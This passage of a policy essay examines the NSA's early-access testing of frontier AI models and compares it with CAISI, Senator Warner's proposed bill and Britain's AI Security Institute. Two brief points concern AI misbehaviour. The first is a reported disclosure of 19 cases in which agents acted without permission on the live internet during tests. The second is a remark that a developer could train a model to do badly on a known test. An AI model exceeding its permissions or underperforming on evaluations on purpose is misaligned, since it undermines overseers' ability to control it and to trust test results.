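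A 30-day head start could be useful to an intelligence agency. Even if other people find half of all private flaws within a year, about 94% of the flaws the agency finds on the first day will still be private after 30 days (0.5^(30/365)). That share could fall quickly once trusted partners start searching with the same model. An agency that cared only about its operations would therefore want to get the model early and have everyone else get it late. Its advice on access may be biased in that direction, but caution about a dangerous model would lead to the same advice, so it is hard to tell which is behind it.

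Secrecy is the best-supported premise. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public can't see the criteria, the companies involved or the reasons for a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to decisions that rest on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on the test, and the answers might include working exploits. Those risks don't justify hiding which models it tested or roughly how they did.

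The order also allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days. Any such limits are in the unpublished framework, so outsiders don't know whether the NSA may use a model in operations while testing it, or whether it must report the flaws it finds to the software's makers. Outsiders would learn more about the conflict of interest from these two rules than from any other part of the programme.

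The fourth premise is the weakest on paper, because the order gives the NSA no power to delay a release. But companies have seen the government impose export controls on Anthropic and, in the separate Pentagon dispute, shut it out of military work. A developer that wants to avoid both might treat the agency's advice as an instruction.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that the agency could favour itself. There is no public case of the NSA recommending a delay to protect an operation.

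### The case for the NSA's role

The agency's defensive job directly counters the first premise, because the networks it protects are also less safe when a flaw stays open. It also publishes warnings for defenders. The notices that the NSA (2026) lists under frontier models include the June statement with its four closest allies and a September advisory, with the FBI and CISA, about Chinese companies copying American models. Both are useful, but the agency gave up nothing by publishing them, because neither revealed a flaw that it could have used.

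The NSA's expertise is a stronger argument. VandeHei writes that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. This is probably right about codebreaking, since few people outside the NSA could judge how close a new result comes to breaking RSA. But the claim is too strong for hacking in general, because CAISI has tested leading models with its British counterpart, and the British institute built its hardest test with help from a private security firm.

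Because the arrangement is voluntary, a company that suspects the NSA of abusing its access can withhold its next model. This gives companies some protection but protects the public much less, because a company might not notice the abuse, or might keep quiet about it to stay on good terms with the government.

The encryption warning is the best evidence in the agency's favour. The NSA spies on foreign communications, so a weakness in common encryption could be extremely valuable to it. Yet it told the world to stop using the vulnerable methods, and did so sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei.

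This doesn't fully answer the argument. The talks began in the summer and the warning came in December, so the NSA knew about the problem months before most of the people it affected did. Preparing a careful disclosure could easily take that long, and outsiders can't judge the delay because the companies have kept the exact dates secret. More importantly, the NSA could not have kept the problem secret for long, because at least two companies had found weaknesses independently and foreign laboratories might find them too. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a weakness it alone had found while testing somebody's model.

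The NSA's record as an adviser on encryption is mixed. In the 1970s it advised on the design of DES, an American encryption standard. The design resisted a kind of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990, but the standard had a short key, which critics blamed on the agency. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led many cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had approved as a standard. NIST dropped the generator the next year. In both cases outsiders could eventually check the agency's advice because the standards were public, but they can't check a classified test.

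### Civilian testing at CAISI

CAISI, the most obvious alternative, was already in place. It belongs to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It has no spies or military hackers, so it gains nothing from an unpatched flaw, and it had published several of its results. The Commerce Department exists partly to help American business, so CAISI could have a different bias, but that would tend to make it too keen to release models rather than keep them.

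A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that they had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks them to let the centre carry on and to publish as much as possible. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted CAISI to work with the agency rather than replace it, because he said published tests help companies avoid unsafe models and help other researchers build better tests.

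The halt must have been partial or temporary. In July CAISI and Britain's institute published their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and CAISI has since released an estimate of how far another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, trails the frontier. One plausible explanation is that the administration is happy for CAISI to point out weaknesses in Chinese models but wants to keep quiet about what American ones can do. If so, the public learns more about Chinese models than about American ones, which its own government has more influence over.

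### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Warner has proposed a bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), that would make early access compulsory. It would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST to develop the tests that determine which abilities pose a serious risk. NIST, the commerce secretary, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose members, and the commerce secretary would add experts from inside and outside the industry. The board would decide by majority vote, and members could not vote on matters from which they or their employers would directly and materially benefit.

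This deals with part of the conflict of interest, because the NSA would have a voice on the board but could not decide by itself what counts as a dangerous model. A strict reading of the voting rule might even bar the NSA's members from decisions that would bring their agency new tools, though the drafters probably meant the rule for companies.

The bill would also give the NSA far more access than the order does. At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to give the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it. The order mentions only "access", which could mean a login. The developer would lose control of the copy it handed over, and the clause that requires access sets no date for returning the weights.

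A developer that broke the rule would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million over a year. The largest companies could afford that, but to avoid enforcement they would have to withdraw the model and give the NSA access within seven days. The bill's definition of a frontier model makes no exception for open weights, so it would close the gap that the White House left in August. But the government could hardly enforce it against a Chinese developer that posts a model online.

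In return for this access, Warner would require the NSA to open a secure test environment to power companies, hospitals' software suppliers and other critical organisations, so that they could try a new model against their own systems before its release. Independent researchers could use the environment too, and the agency could restrict what they publish only to protect classified or proprietary information. Outside testing would make it harder for the NSA to give a misleading account of a model.

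### Britain's AI Security Institute

In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models, while GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, does the spying. The institute publishes much of what it finds, including the results of the Zero Energy test, but not the exploits. It also publishes its own mistakes. In August it disclosed 19 cases in which agents had acted without permission on the live internet during earlier tests, Nextgov reports. The public would have been much less likely to hear of these accidents if they had happened in a classified programme.

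The separation is incomplete. The National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, and the NSA's British counterparts said in April that they could use Mythos Preview through the institute. This arrangement is an improvement because the agencies get early access without running the tests, but a company that gives the institute a model can't assume that only testers will use it.

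The institute also depends on companies' goodwill, because it can't require access or stop a release. Most of the models it tests come from American companies, which answer first to the US government. If that government told them to stop sharing unreleased models abroad, as it briefly did with foreign users in June, Britain would have to wait for the public versions.

| | Who decides which models count | Is early access compulsory? | Does the public see results? | Does the tester also spy? |
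|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | The NSA's director | No | No | Yes |
| CAISI | Nobody; it only tests | No | Some, recently on Chinese models | No |
| Warner's bill | A mixed board at NIST | Yes | Outside researchers could publish, with limits | Yes |
| Britain's institute | Nobody; it only tests | No | Often | No |

These arrangements could be combined. The NSA could keep testing models for the abilities it understands best, while a civilian body decided which models were covered and published the results in outline. This would not settle what happens to the software flaws that the agency finds during a test. If the NSA had to report them to the software's makers, and only officials outside the intelligence agencies could grant exceptions, it would lose most of its reason to want a longer head start. It would also lose some useful exploits. But developers lend their models so that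 the government can make software safer, and they would have less reason to do so if flaws found in the tests were left unfixed.
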